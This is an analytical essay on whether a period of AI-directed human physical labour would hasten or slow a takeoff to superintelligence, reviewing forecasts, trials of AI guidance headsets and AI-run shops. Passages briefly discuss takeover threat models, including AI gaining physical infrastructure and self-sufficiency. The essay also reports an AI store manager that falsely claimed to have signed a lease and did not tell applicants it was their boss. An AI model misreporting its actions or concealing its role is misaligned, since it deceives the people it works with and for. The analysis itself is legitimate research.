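# Whether a period of AI-directed human labour would raise or lower the risk of rapid takeoff to superintelligence

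## What is a teleoperated-human phase, and what would count as a rapid takeoff?

A teleoperated-human phase is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do most of the thinking in physical production (building, manufacturing, mining, repair) while people still do most of the manual work. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the economics and risks of advanced AI, described how this might look in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He said that with machine thinking so abundant, people would be "more valuable for their hands than their heads". In his example, a worker with no training in the job wears a headset with a smartphone on it, through which an AI system sees and hears the work and coaches the worker through each movement more skilfully than any human guide could. The hardware is ordinary, since the world already has billions of smartphones.

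Hardly anyone has directly argued whether such a period would raise or lower the risk of a rapid takeoff to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The phase is mostly mentioned in passing, as a step towards something else. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising an 80,000 Hours interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes unskilled builders coached by AI over the phone as a possible stage before robots. Kokotajlo's AI 2027 scenario also has AI directing workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that AI scientists might manage people who run extra experiments until robots can run them. The fullest treatment is *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who call it rough.

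Several people describe the same step, but they have been reading each other's work for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson's earlier *Takeoff speeds report* credits Shulman with "introducing many of the core ideas" and thanks Kokotajlo for feedback.

### People in the robot's place

Teleoperation usually means a person controlling a machine from a distance. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* describes how robotics researchers use it to collect training data. A person operates the robot's arm, and the robot learns from the recording. In a teleoperated-human phase, the roles are reversed, and an AI directs a person's physical work.

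A small research literature exists on this reversal, though with a human expert steering rather than an AI. In Black and Salcudean (2025), *Robotic versus Human Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound*, an expert moved a dummy ultrasound probe. A second person, wearing a mixed-reality headset, saw a virtual probe make the same movements and kept a real probe lined up with it. *Mixed Reality Tele-Ultrasound over 750 km* (2024) describes this second person as a "flexible, cognitive robot". *ChameleonControl* (2023) applied a similar idea to teaching. A stand-in at the front of a classroom sees a remote instructor's hands laid over their own view and copies them.

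Black and Salcudean also compared the human follower with a robot. Fifteen volunteers used a human follower, a robot arm and their own hands to scan a training block with artificial blood vessels. The full task took an average of 229 seconds through the follower, 225 through the robot and 196 by hand. The human followers pressed more steadily than the robot. They could not see the ultrasound image, so they contributed only the hand movements. In this bench test of one delicate task, people served as actuators about as well as a good robot arm, which supports half of Shulman's picture. A person supplied the skill, so the test doesn't show whether an AI system could do the expert's part.

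AI-directed human labour is physical work by people who follow detailed, real-time instructions from an AI system. A teleoperated-human phase requires most physical production to be organised this way, so one building site could use AI-directed labour without starting such a phase.

### Why the thinking might come first

The phase can only happen if AI learns to direct physical work before robots learn to do it. Davidson and Hadshar give three reasons to expect that order. The cognitive tasks that matter most, above all AI research, are less varied than physical ones. Office work produces documents and meeting notes that an AI system can learn from, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. And cognitive tasks happen entirely on computers, so they avoid the frictions of the physical world. Inference Magazine adds that trial and error costs more for physical tasks. A language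 model can attempt a maths problem repeatedly and cheaply, but each attempt at driving requires a car, which a failed attempt can wreck.

Robots are also scarce. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites the International Federation of Robotics' count of 4.664 million industrial robots in use in 2024, with 542,000 installed that year. The few billion human workers in Shulman's account outnumber these robots by several hundred to one, and conventional industrial robots are best at repetitive jobs in a fixed setting.

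How long the phase could last depends on why humanoid robots are not yet useful. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR leans towards the view that the problem is the software. If that is right, an AI good enough to direct people would soon be good enough to run the humanoids that factories already make by the thousand, and the phase would be short. Shulman similarly thinks robot hands are expensive partly because manufacturers make few of them, since nobody has the software to use them well. Lee thinks the problem is the hardware. No robot hand matches the human sense of touch, and a prototype that needs repair after a few days is a poor replacement for a human body that works for decades. He thinks AI could run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before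 robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

Lee's best evidence is about durability. The other evidence is the slow spread of sidewalk delivery robots and self-driving taxis. Human engineers fix the problems with these machines, so their slow spread may be a poor guide to a world where machines do abundant engineering work.

Davidson and Hadshar place the phase at the start of a sequence of three stages:

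- AI-directed human labour, in which AI raises the output of human workers by advising each of them in real time, improving the processes of whole factories and coordinating many people on one project.
- Fully autonomous robot factories, in which robots and other machines replace human physical labour and can build more of themselves.
- Nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures, faster than large machines can.

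The boundaries between stages are blurry because robots would take over tasks gradually, and people would keep the ones where they still had a strong advantage. The first and second stages differ in the kind of growth they allow. Directing people yields a one-time gain, because people can only work so efficiently and AI cannot manufacture more of them. Davidson and Hadshar put this gain very roughly at tenfold. Robot factories that build robot factories allow growth to continue until they run into physical limits.

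### Two takeoffs, and a test for speed

"Takeoff" has two meanings here, and the phase may affect them differently. Capability takeoff is the rise of AI from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. Industrial takeoff, which Davidson and Hadshar call the industrial explosion, is the rise in physical output that follows when AI takes over directing physical work and then doing it.

A software feedback loop would mainly drive capability takeoff. AI improves AI software on existing chips, which yields better AI researchers, who improve the software further. Shulman expects this loop to run first because a software improvement upgrades every available chip at once, while a new chip design takes months to reach production and doesn't improve existing chips. He expects AI-directed human labour to come next, followed by the conversion of car plants to make robots. By the time software gains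 run out, Shulman said, AI would already be "wildly super intelligent". On that account, the teleoperated-human phase would come too late to affect capability takeoff and would matter only for industrial takeoff. It could affect both if AI became good at directing physical work before software gains ran out, or if a shortage of chips and electricity stalled the loop. Davidson and Hadshar expect industrial growth to feed back into AI by supplying more energy and computing power.

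Industrial takeoff needs far more than software. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* lists requirements for automated production including robots, chips, chip factories, refined silicon, machine tools, energy, roads and bridges. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect industrial takeoff to start later and go more slowly than a software takeoff. They estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, and that of robots perhaps every one to four years. A newly trained AI system can immediately run as millions of copies, but even a perfect humanoid robot design would take years to manufacture in the millions.

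Expert surveys show a similar gap between what AI can do and what it has taken over. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between capability, deployment and social transformation. It reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Forecasts of capability have since moved much earlier, but the 69-year gap between the two answers is still notable, although the wording of the questions probably explains some of it.

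The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose categories AI Impacts records, reserved "fast" for a takeoff of minutes to days and used "moderate" for months or years. Most current argument is about the moderate range, and a capability takeoff of months or a few years counts as rapid here. The length of a takeoff also depends on the starting point chosen. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, measured the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gave about a 25% chance that this would take less than a year and 50% that it would take less than three, assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2100. When Davidson counted from the automation of 20% of AI research instead, the chance of less than three years fell to about 30%,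 even though the forecast of the technology was the same.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test based on economic output rather than intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% today, so the world economy would grow faster than ever before even in a "slow" takeoff. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, expected a slow takeoff because someone will build a slightly worse version of very powerful AI first, and that version will already transform the economy.

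A teleoperated-human phase could count as either a slow or a fast takeoff under Christiano's test, depending on how quickly output rises. It seems likely to produce his four-year doubling, because it gives AI a way to raise physical output before robots are ready. But a forum version of Davidson and Hadshar's *The industrial explosion* suggests that the tenfold gain could come "within a few years". If world output rose by the same factor evenly over five years, it would grow by 58% a year. It would more than double in four years without doubling in any single year, so the takeoff would count as slow. If the rise took three years, output would grow by 115% a year. It would double in the first year, before any four-year doubling was complete, so the takeoff would count as fast, even though robots had done little of the work and the gain was about to run out. This calculation is an inference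 that neither Christiano nor Davidson and Hadshar make, but it shows that the test measures how quickly people adopt AI as well as how quickly AI improves.

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes the opposite mismatch, in which AI improves gradually but remains a small part of the economy until just before it becomes transformative, so output barely moves and then leaps. World output is also an awkward measure of physical growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a sector can shrink as a share of the economy because it has become so productive, as American agriculture did over the twentieth century, and they prefer to track physical expansion directly. Christiano's test is best used as a rough gauge of AI's total effect on the economy, and capability takeoff and industrial takeoff should be judged separately.

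### Compared with what?

Whether the phase speeds anything up depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose AI becomes able to direct most physical work in year 0 and good, cheap robots arrive in year 10, roughly the gap Lee has in mind.

One alternative to this phase is a ten-year wait for better robots, during which AI is confined to desk work and people go on building and repairing things under human supervision. Compared with that, the phase almost certainly brings physical growth forward, because it gives AI the use of billions of human hands. Shulman argues along these lines in response to Patel's worry that existing robots are too clumsy for the work an AI might need done.

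In another alternative, the robots arrive in year 0, together with the capable AI. Cotra's forecast leans toward this alternative because it assumes that companies will automate physical work and software in parallel. Here the phase looks like a delay, because the economy depends for ten years on human workers, who sleep, take years to train in some skills even with a coach, and cannot build copies of themselves as the robots could. The same ten years of directed labour therefore speed up industrial takeoff on the first comparison and slow it down on the second.

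People might also refuse to be directed by AI. Davidson and Hadshar note that none of their stages is inevitable, since people may choose not to pursue explosive growth, and Lee hopes that workers would not accept being directed this way. Refusal could come from workers or legislatures, and it could be complete or limited to a few countries. The result would differ from the world where AI waits, because a firm that cannot find willing workers has more reason to pay for robots. Comparing the phase with refusal is the most useful of the three comparisons for policy, since only this one depends on a decision about the phase itself.

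Most writing on the subject compares the phase with waiting, often implicitly. That comparison almost guarantees that the phase will look like an acceleration.

### What "risk" could mean

The risk of rapid takeoff could mean the chance that takeoff is rapid, the date it begins, or the harm it does if it comes. The phase could move these in different directions. If AI-directed workers built chip plants and power stations more quickly, superintelligence might come earlier. But if the phase also spread AI's effects over a longer period, while robots were still some way off, takeoff might be less abrupt.

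*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* defends a trade of this kind. It argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a sudden one and more likely if advanced AI comes soon, and that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it. On that view, it can be worth accepting an earlier date in exchange for a slower takeoff. The usual term, "slow takeoff", obscures the earlier date. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that a gradual takeoff may reach powerful AI sooner, because developers use each improvement to help make the next one, and proposes the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

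Harm depends partly on speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert F. Kennedy's view that the Cuban missile crisis would have gone quite differently, and been far riskier, if the decisions had been due within twenty-four hours. Davidson and Hadshar argue that a fast industrial explosion could give the leading nation a decisive military advantage. They add that, other things equal, it would let AI overthrow humanity sooner, since many routes to an AI takeover depend on new physical infrastructure under AI control. They also concede that AI direction might take away some of workers' freedom, a harm that could occur without any takeoff.

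Cotra thinks AI would probably need to be self-sufficient to cause human extinction, meaning that it would control enough machinery to maintain and copy itself if every human died. During a teleoperated-human phase, AI would not yet be self-sufficient, because it would still need people to mine quartz and fix power lines. The phase could therefore make superintelligence arrive sooner and still leave some years in which killing everyone would also shut the AI down.

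## How well can AI systems direct people's work today?

The most careful test of whether AI can help beginners do skilled physical work found little benefit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the leading AI chatbots as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the people judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

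Four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished all three core tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

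Other measures favoured the AI group, which had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this pooled analysis after the fact because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, but it suggests that any benefit was modest.

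Language models help novices much more when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to them raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Part of the difference probably comes from how people used the chatbots in the lab. The AI could not watch them work, so they had to notice problems and describe them, then judge the replies. 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. The advice was also often wrong. The AI group placed their first orders for materials sooner than the internet group, but were about equally likely to order the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration is better than text at conveying tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers use but nobody has written down.

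The trial tested advice given on request. In AI-directed human labour, the system would watch people work and speak without being asked, and the trial provides little evidence of how well that would work.

The trial also tested old models. Participants used those available between June and August 2025, and one of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), counted four new frontier models launched while it was running. In the same post, the organiser warns that such trials may understate what AI can do in practice, because participants are slow to learn how to use it and developers need months to build tools around a new model, and proposes repeating in-depth trials about twice a year. Today's models are far stronger, and a repeat might well find a clear gain. But better answers alone would not be enough if beginners still don't know what to ask.

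### Systems that watch the work

Several groups have built AI systems that offer guidance without being asked. *LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025) describes one for laboratories. A scientist wears smart glasses that stream video to a server, where an AI model compares the last few seconds of footage with the written procedure. The model then sends back the next step, or a warning if the scientist has skipped a precaution or got the timing wrong.

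General-purpose models were bad at directing people's work in 2025. The LabOS team filmed more than 200 laboratory sessions and asked leading models to write out the procedure in each video and spot mistakes. On a scale of 0 to 5, the best model scored 2.86 for the procedure, and the leading models scored about 2 for the mistakes. The team then trained its own model on laboratory video, and the largest version detected errors with over 90% accuracy on videos it had not seen. The weakness therefore came at least partly from a shortage of suitable training data, which a developer can fix for one kind of workplace at a time.

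The evidence that LabOS improves people's work is thin. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* reports that junior scientists who trained with the system for a week got results virtually indistinguishable from those of experts. But this is the judgement of Le Cong, who co-leads the project, and it covers only one procedure. The LabOS paper has no comparison group of juniors who trained without the glasses. Stanford University lists the system as a laboratory prototype.

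Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*, did compare novices with and without guidance. They tested a headset system called APEX in a cleanroom for making microscopic devices. APEX splits the job between four AI agents:

- A planning agent writes the procedure as an ordered list of steps.
- A context agent describes what the headset camera shows.
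- A step-tracking agent works out which step the wearer has reached.
- An analysis agent compares the wearer's actions with that step, answers questions and gives corrections.

When a wearer set a machine to 100 watts for 10 seconds, for example, APEX warned that the step required 50 watts for 30 seconds. It recognised four kinds of mistake with an average accuracy of 96%. Novices who used APEX to run an etching machine were as productive as a typical experienced user, while novices with only a manual often failed to finish. In a coating task, the guided novices got the film thickness right on their first attempt, while those with the manual either produced no continuous film or missed the target thickness by a wide margin.

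This is the closest result yet to Shulman's picture of an untrained worker performing like a trained one. But the unaided novices had only a manual, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from having an AI watch the work and how much would have come from any clear, well-timed instructions. APEX also learned from recordings of experts carrying out the same steps, so it was largely passing on human skill. Five of the study's authors work for a company, UltraReality Technology.

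APEX also suggested a different way to transfer a layer onto a new kind of soft brain probe when researchers had trouble with that step. In another test, finding suitable coating settings took two measurements with APEX, compared with twelve without it. Experienced researchers were working alongside the system, so this is better evidence that AI can collaborate with experts than that it can direct people's work.

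### Coaching the hands

AI systems can identify the next step in a task more easily than they can correct a movement while someone makes it. LabOS queries its model every five to ten seconds, which is fast enough to catch a wrong ingredient but too slow to correct a hand movement as it happens.

Faster coaching has helped beginners learn to weld. In *WeldAR*, Xu, Purnamasari and colleagues (2026) built a headset into a welding helmet and attached a tracker to the torch. As 24 beginners welded, the display showed whether their speed, their distance from the metal and two torch angles were within the right range. Each beginner also practised with video instruction, for comparison. They welded better with the headset, and the advantage remained in tests without live feedback. But this worked because the designers had already reduced good beginner welding to four measurements. Shulman's imagined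 coach would need to respond this quickly and handle whatever jobs turned up, and neither LabOS nor WeldAR does both.

More modest guidance also saves time. In *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly*, Li, Kreimeier and colleagues (2026) had 29 scrub nurses assemble instruments during simulated knee operations. A headset that highlighted the right parts and showed how they fitted together cut assembly time by 21% compared with a paper manual, with no significant change in errors. Nurses who had used the instruments fewer than four times benefited most. The system recognised the instruments by itself, but people had to write its instructions.

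Some of the benefit may come from step-by-step instructions rather than from AI. In *Productivity and learning effects of augmented reality head-mounted displays* (Gürerk, Bohné and Alvarez Alonso, 2025), 23 apprentices repaired damaged windscreens by following a fixed script on either a headset or a phone. Both groups took just under 50 minutes the first time. Four weeks later, the headset group averaged 35 minutes and the phone group 40. The headset group's repairs were better in the first round but not in the second. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a phone could deliver much of the benefit of such instructions, which matters because Shulman's scenario relies on smartphones.

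Evidence from warehouses is even weaker. Gürerk and colleagues cite experiments with only five participants, in which headsets helped people pick items for batches of orders faster.

A head-mounted camera also captures only part of a scene. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, describes simulated emergencies in which ambulance crews wore camera glasses and a remote doctor gave them instructions. Communication broke down less often than over the radio, but calls took longer than by phone. Shared visual attention between crew and doctor averaged only 56%. The crews also overheard less of their own colleagues' talk, which made teamwork harder. An AI system might follow the video more attentively than a busy doctor, but it would have the same partial view, and its instructions could also distract the team.

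Some people already use AI tools to guide them through physical work, without waiting for better trials. In *Generative Tutorial* (2026), a study of AI-generated visual instructions for physical tasks, 14 of the 24 participants had done so. They were aged 20 to 32 and recruited through university mailing lists, so the share among building workers could be very different.

### What happens to skilled workers

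Much larger studies have measured how AI advice affects desk workers of different skill levels. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

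*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a randomised experiment at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba. An AI assistant drafted a diagnosis of each customer's problem and a proposed solution, which customer-service agents could use, edit or ignore. Chats became shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but they were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. The weakest agents gained most. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem.

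Ni and colleagues think that decline happened because the AI disrupted the best agents' routines. These agents handled several chats at once, and with the assistant they spent longer away from each conversation and replied more slowly in its later stages. Too much trust in the AI is an unlikely explanation, since the best agents followed its suggestions less than others did.

The gains for novices give some support to the idea that AI could turn unskilled people into useful builders. The losses among the best workers suggest that directing everyone in the same way would waste some existing skill, at least until the AI knows more than those workers do. Experienced people may want a different kind of help. The scientists in *Beyond the Desk* (2026) often asked for help remembering things or noticing problems, such as a system that would detect an open incubator door in another room and sound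 an alert.

The results of the two customer-service studies don't apply directly to physical work, because a support agent can paste in a suggested reply but a builder has to carry out a suggestion by hand. The support agents were also free to reject the advice, so these studies, like the laboratory trial, measure assistance rather than direction. A worker who had to follow every instruction might do better if the AI is good, or much worse if it is not.

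### Software that already gives orders

Outside experiments, many people already take instructions from software, a practice known as algorithmic management. In many warehouses, a program assigns workers the next item to fetch, sets a target pace and records whether they keep up. Delivery apps offer each job to a courier, suggest a route and track the trip. The software selects the next task but usually doesn't coach the worker in how to do it.

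Algorithms can assign work to people at large scale. On Alibaba's marketplace Taobao, an algorithm matches customers who need a person with human agents. The service received about 400,000 requests a day for after-sales chats during the experiment that Ni and colleagues report. They also cite research showing that algorithmic assignment can raise productivity when workers think the process is fair. But people usually write narrow rules for assignment software and break the jobs into small pieces beforehand.

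An AI system has much more freedom at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. The startup Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and deals with suppliers, while human staff greet customers and restock shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Luna also advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two people.

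Luna also made basic management errors. SFist (2026) reports that Luna did not tell applicants up front that their only boss would be an AI. It failed to schedule anyone for the opening day, then persuaded a new employee to come in at the last minute. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, citing NBC News, adds that Luna tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while using the country menu on a contractor website, and claimed to have signed the lease, which only a human could legally do. Andon Labs legally employs and pays the staff, and its founders helped with the lease and permits. These accounts all date from the shop's first weeks, so Luna may have improved since.

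By June, Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs ran both shops and cafés this way. A lead agent acts as chief executive, and other agents handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. So an AI agent can recruit people and give them work, though none of the reports describes one teaching a barista to make coffee.

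RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for single jobs. The customer sets a task, a place and the proof required, such as a photograph. Someone nearby takes the job, and the site releases the payment once the customer approves the proof. The site's examples include inspecting a shopfront and collecting a package.

In early December 2026, RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) had reported 776,000 sign-ups in July, so the initial rush seems to have ended. RentAHuman's homepage doesn't give the number of completed tasks, which would be a far better measure of use.

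The limited evidence suggests that work is scarce. Early press coverage counted about 11,000 jobs posted on RentAHuman when more than half a million people had signed up, or roughly one for every 45 people. The reporter for Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. Some posted jobs also go undone. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, describes a $40 parcel collection that attracted 30 applicants but was not completed. People post jobs too, so not every job comes from an AI, and heise online's *Rent a human* notes that some are nonsense that probably exists to feed the hype.

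The site shows that willing workers are easy to find, at least when registration is free. It has too few AI systems with useful physical jobs to offer. According to Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, its founder wants agents to "orchestrate global labor", but the present service is mostly a notice board with secure payment.

### Assigning, coaching and coordinating

A teleoperated-human phase would need AI to do three things that these cases mostly show separately. The first is assigning tasks, which means deciding what needs doing, choosing someone to do it and checking the result. Software already does this for large numbers of people in routine work. AI agents can also do it in less structured settings, as Andon Market shows, but they make mistakes that a competent human manager would rarely make.

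Coaching someone through a task is harder, and the evidence covers a much narrower range of work. APEX helped novices complete unfamiliar cleanroom procedures, and WeldAR improved beginners' welding technique. Both used specialised equipment for a well-defined task. No strong trial has yet tested whether a general AI system can guide an untrained person through a varied day's work on a building site, where the plans may be wrong, a part may be missing and other people may be in the way.

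No one appears to have publicly tried using an AI system to coordinate thousands of people on one project. Directing thousands of people on separate tasks would not count. Ni and colleagues note that Alibaba's agents work independently and that one agent's performance does not directly affect another's. On a power station, by contrast, a late delivery can leave several crews idle, and a fault in the foundations can undo the work of every crew that builds on them. An AI directing the whole project would have to notice such problems, change the plan and give thousands of people new instructions that are consistent with each other.

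Even so, AI could become good at coordinating projects before it becomes good at coaching workers. Much of coordination is scheduling, ordering and messaging, the kind of computer-based work that Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to master first. A human foreman could then do the coaching while an AI ran the project, which would bring some of the benefits of directed labour without a headset for every worker. This is a guess based on the order in which AI's abilities have developed so far, and testing it on a large construction project would be expensive.

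## How much could directed human labour add to physical output?

Davidson and Hadshar estimate a roughly tenfold rise in physical output by multiplying three factors: better workers (about 2 times), better-run organisations (about 3 times) and more people in manual work (about 2 times). The product is 12, which they round to 10 because all three numbers are rough.

Davidson and Hadshar base the first factor on how much workers in the same job differ. *Individual Differences in Productivity*, co-written by the psychologist Frank Schmidt, found that in a set of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced about 1.2 times the average. If output follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best in 740, produces 1.6 times the average. A second study implies 1.9 times, in which case output per worker would nearly double if coaching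 brought almost everyone up to that level. Davidson and Hadshar think AI might also push people past today's best workers.

Productivity varies more between firms than between workers. They calculate that moving a firm up by two standard deviations would multiply its productivity by 1.7 to 3.7, drawing on three papers, including one from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and a McKinsey report on labour productivity. They use two standard deviations here, rather than three, because a firm's productivity depends partly on its equipment, which AI could not improve that quickly without advanced robots.

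The third factor is that Davidson and Hadshar expect many office workers to move into manual jobs once AI does the office work. They think this "could easily be another 2X", but no study supports that estimate.

Shulman gave a similar figure, 5 to 10 times, in the interview with Patel, but based it on incomes. Average income worldwide is about $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries can earn more than $100,000. He argued that workers everywhere could become about as productive as those in rich countries if an AI coach supplied the missing skill. He called this a naive view because it leaves out the time needed to build new tools for these workers.

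The two estimates therefore support each other less than they seem to. Davidson and Hadshar mostly compare workers and firms within rich countries, while Shulman compares rich countries with poor ones. Much of the gap between countries comes from things a coach cannot provide, such as cranes, paved roads and reliable electricity.

### Testing the three factors

The worker factor has the best evidence. People in the same firm mostly share the same equipment and location, so the differences in their output probably have a lot to do with skill and effort. Some of the differences come from strength, stamina or motivation, though, and instructions through an earpiece won't fix a physical limit such as a bad back. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found an average gain of 15% among customer-support agents, which is far below a doubling. That gain came from optional advice on desk work, so it doesn't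 set an upper limit for directed physical labour, but a twofold gain would require coaching to turn ordinary workers into some of the best in their trade.

The estimate could also be too low. One critic pointed out that a bell curve rules out extreme differences by assumption, and that measures such as the number of dishes a cook prepares miss quality and consistency. If the best manual workers are many times better than average, matching them would be worth far more than a doubling. But the critic had no data on manual workers to support this, and the more exceptional the best workers are, the less likely coaching is to bring everyone else up to their level.

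The firm factor is the largest of the three and the most doubtful. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts that uses US industry data to model an automated economy, gives a much smaller estimate. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces roughly 50% more per unit of input than the average plant. A 2019 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues traced about a third of the productivity gap between plants to management, research, computing and workers' education, which AI might plausibly improve. The rest came from factors such as pricing, location and measurement error. Closing that third of the gap would raise a plant's output by about 12%, and the series assumes 10% outside manufacturing.

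In one calculation better management triples output, and in another it adds about a tenth. Part of the difference is that Davidson and Hadshar aim for roughly the 98th percentile rather than the 90th. But even two standard deviations on the plant data in the series would be slightly less than a doubling. The sources also measure productivity differently. The McKinsey report uses output per worker, which is higher wherever workers have better machines, while the series uses output per unit of all inputs, including machines. The second measure is more relevant to a phase in which AI takes over the management of existing factories, and it suggests a gain well below threefold. Neither calculation rules out the possibility that AI could run factories better than any firm does now.

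The factors also overlap. A firm with excellent workers will look like an excellent firm, and workers' education is one of the four things Bloom and colleagues used to explain the gaps between plants, so multiplying 2 by 3 counts some of that skill twice. The third factor works against the first, because people arriving from offices would probably start worse at manual work than those already doing it, and AI would have to coach them further.

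The manual workforce might be able to double in a rich country where most people work in offices or shops. Across the world, manual workers already far outnumber office workers, so there are too few office workers to double the manual workforce, although farm labourers could shift into factories if machines took over more of the farming. Workers would have to be offered enough pay to move. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, expects early investors in robot factories to bid up the prices of physical goods, and thinks more people might then move into factories for as long as the boom lasted. His essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), draws on the same modelling as the series.

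Shulman's estimate of this factor is much larger. He suggested that physical hand motions might be only about 10% of the work people do now, because even factory workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to do. If AI did the looking and deciding, a rich country could increase its supply of manual labour tenfold. This assumes that workers pause only to think, but they also stop because they are tired or waiting for a part, a machine or a colleague.

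### More workers, same machines

Multiplying the factors also assumes that machines keep pace with people. A factory that doubles its workforce and makes each worker twice as good still has the same presses, ovens and loading bays. Economists often describe this with a simple formula:

output = efficiency × machines^0.4 × labour^0.6

Suppose better management triples efficiency, while better workers and more workers together quadruple the effective amount of labour. If the stock of machines and buildings stays the same, output rises to 3 × 4^0.6, or about 6.9, times its original level. The exponent 0.6 is labour's share of income, a typical figure for a rich country.

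In this formula, extra labour can replace machines fairly easily. Economists measure this ease of replacement with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 here. At 0.5, close to many estimates for manufacturing, quadrupling labour multiplies output by 1.8 instead of 2.3, and the total multiple falls to about 5.5. At zero, as when every truck needs exactly one driver, the extra labour adds nothing and only the threefold efficiency gain remains.

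The result also depends on whether better management gets more out of both workers and machines or only saves labour. The table gives the rise in output for each case, along with a version that uses the 12% gain from the plant data. All of them assume that worker productivity and the manual workforce both double.

| Gain from better management | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
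| Triples output from workers and machines alike | 6.9 times | 5.5 times |
| Triples output per worker only | 4.4 times | 2.2 times |
| Adds 12% to output from workers and machines alike | 2.6 times | 2.0 times |

None of these amounts to a tenfold gain. A twofold to sevenfold gain is more plausible before firms have built many new machines, and the lower half of that range looks more likely because the threefold management factor is poorly supported.

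Plant data provide another check on the formula. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares how American factories operate now with how they would operate if staffed around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation. With free labour, the switch would let the economy's machinery reproduce itself about 40% faster, which implies that existing plants could produce at most about 40% more. Running every plant 168 hours a week, with no stops for maintenance or cooling, would slightly more than double output. The formula's estimate that quadrupling labour would multiply output by 2.3 is therefore about what factories could manage if their machines never stopped.

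The limit is tighter in some industries than in others. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's work noted that metal and chemical plants already run day and night, so better workers would add little there. Repair and much building work depend less on big machines, so directed workers could probably achieve more in those trades.

A tenfold increase becomes possible again once firms build more machines. If better management saves only labour, output first rises to 4.4 times its original level. It then reaches 12 times that level if firms invest until they have as much machinery per unit of output as before. Davidson and Hadshar's figure is easier to defend as a description of where output might end up after this investment than as a prediction for the first few years.

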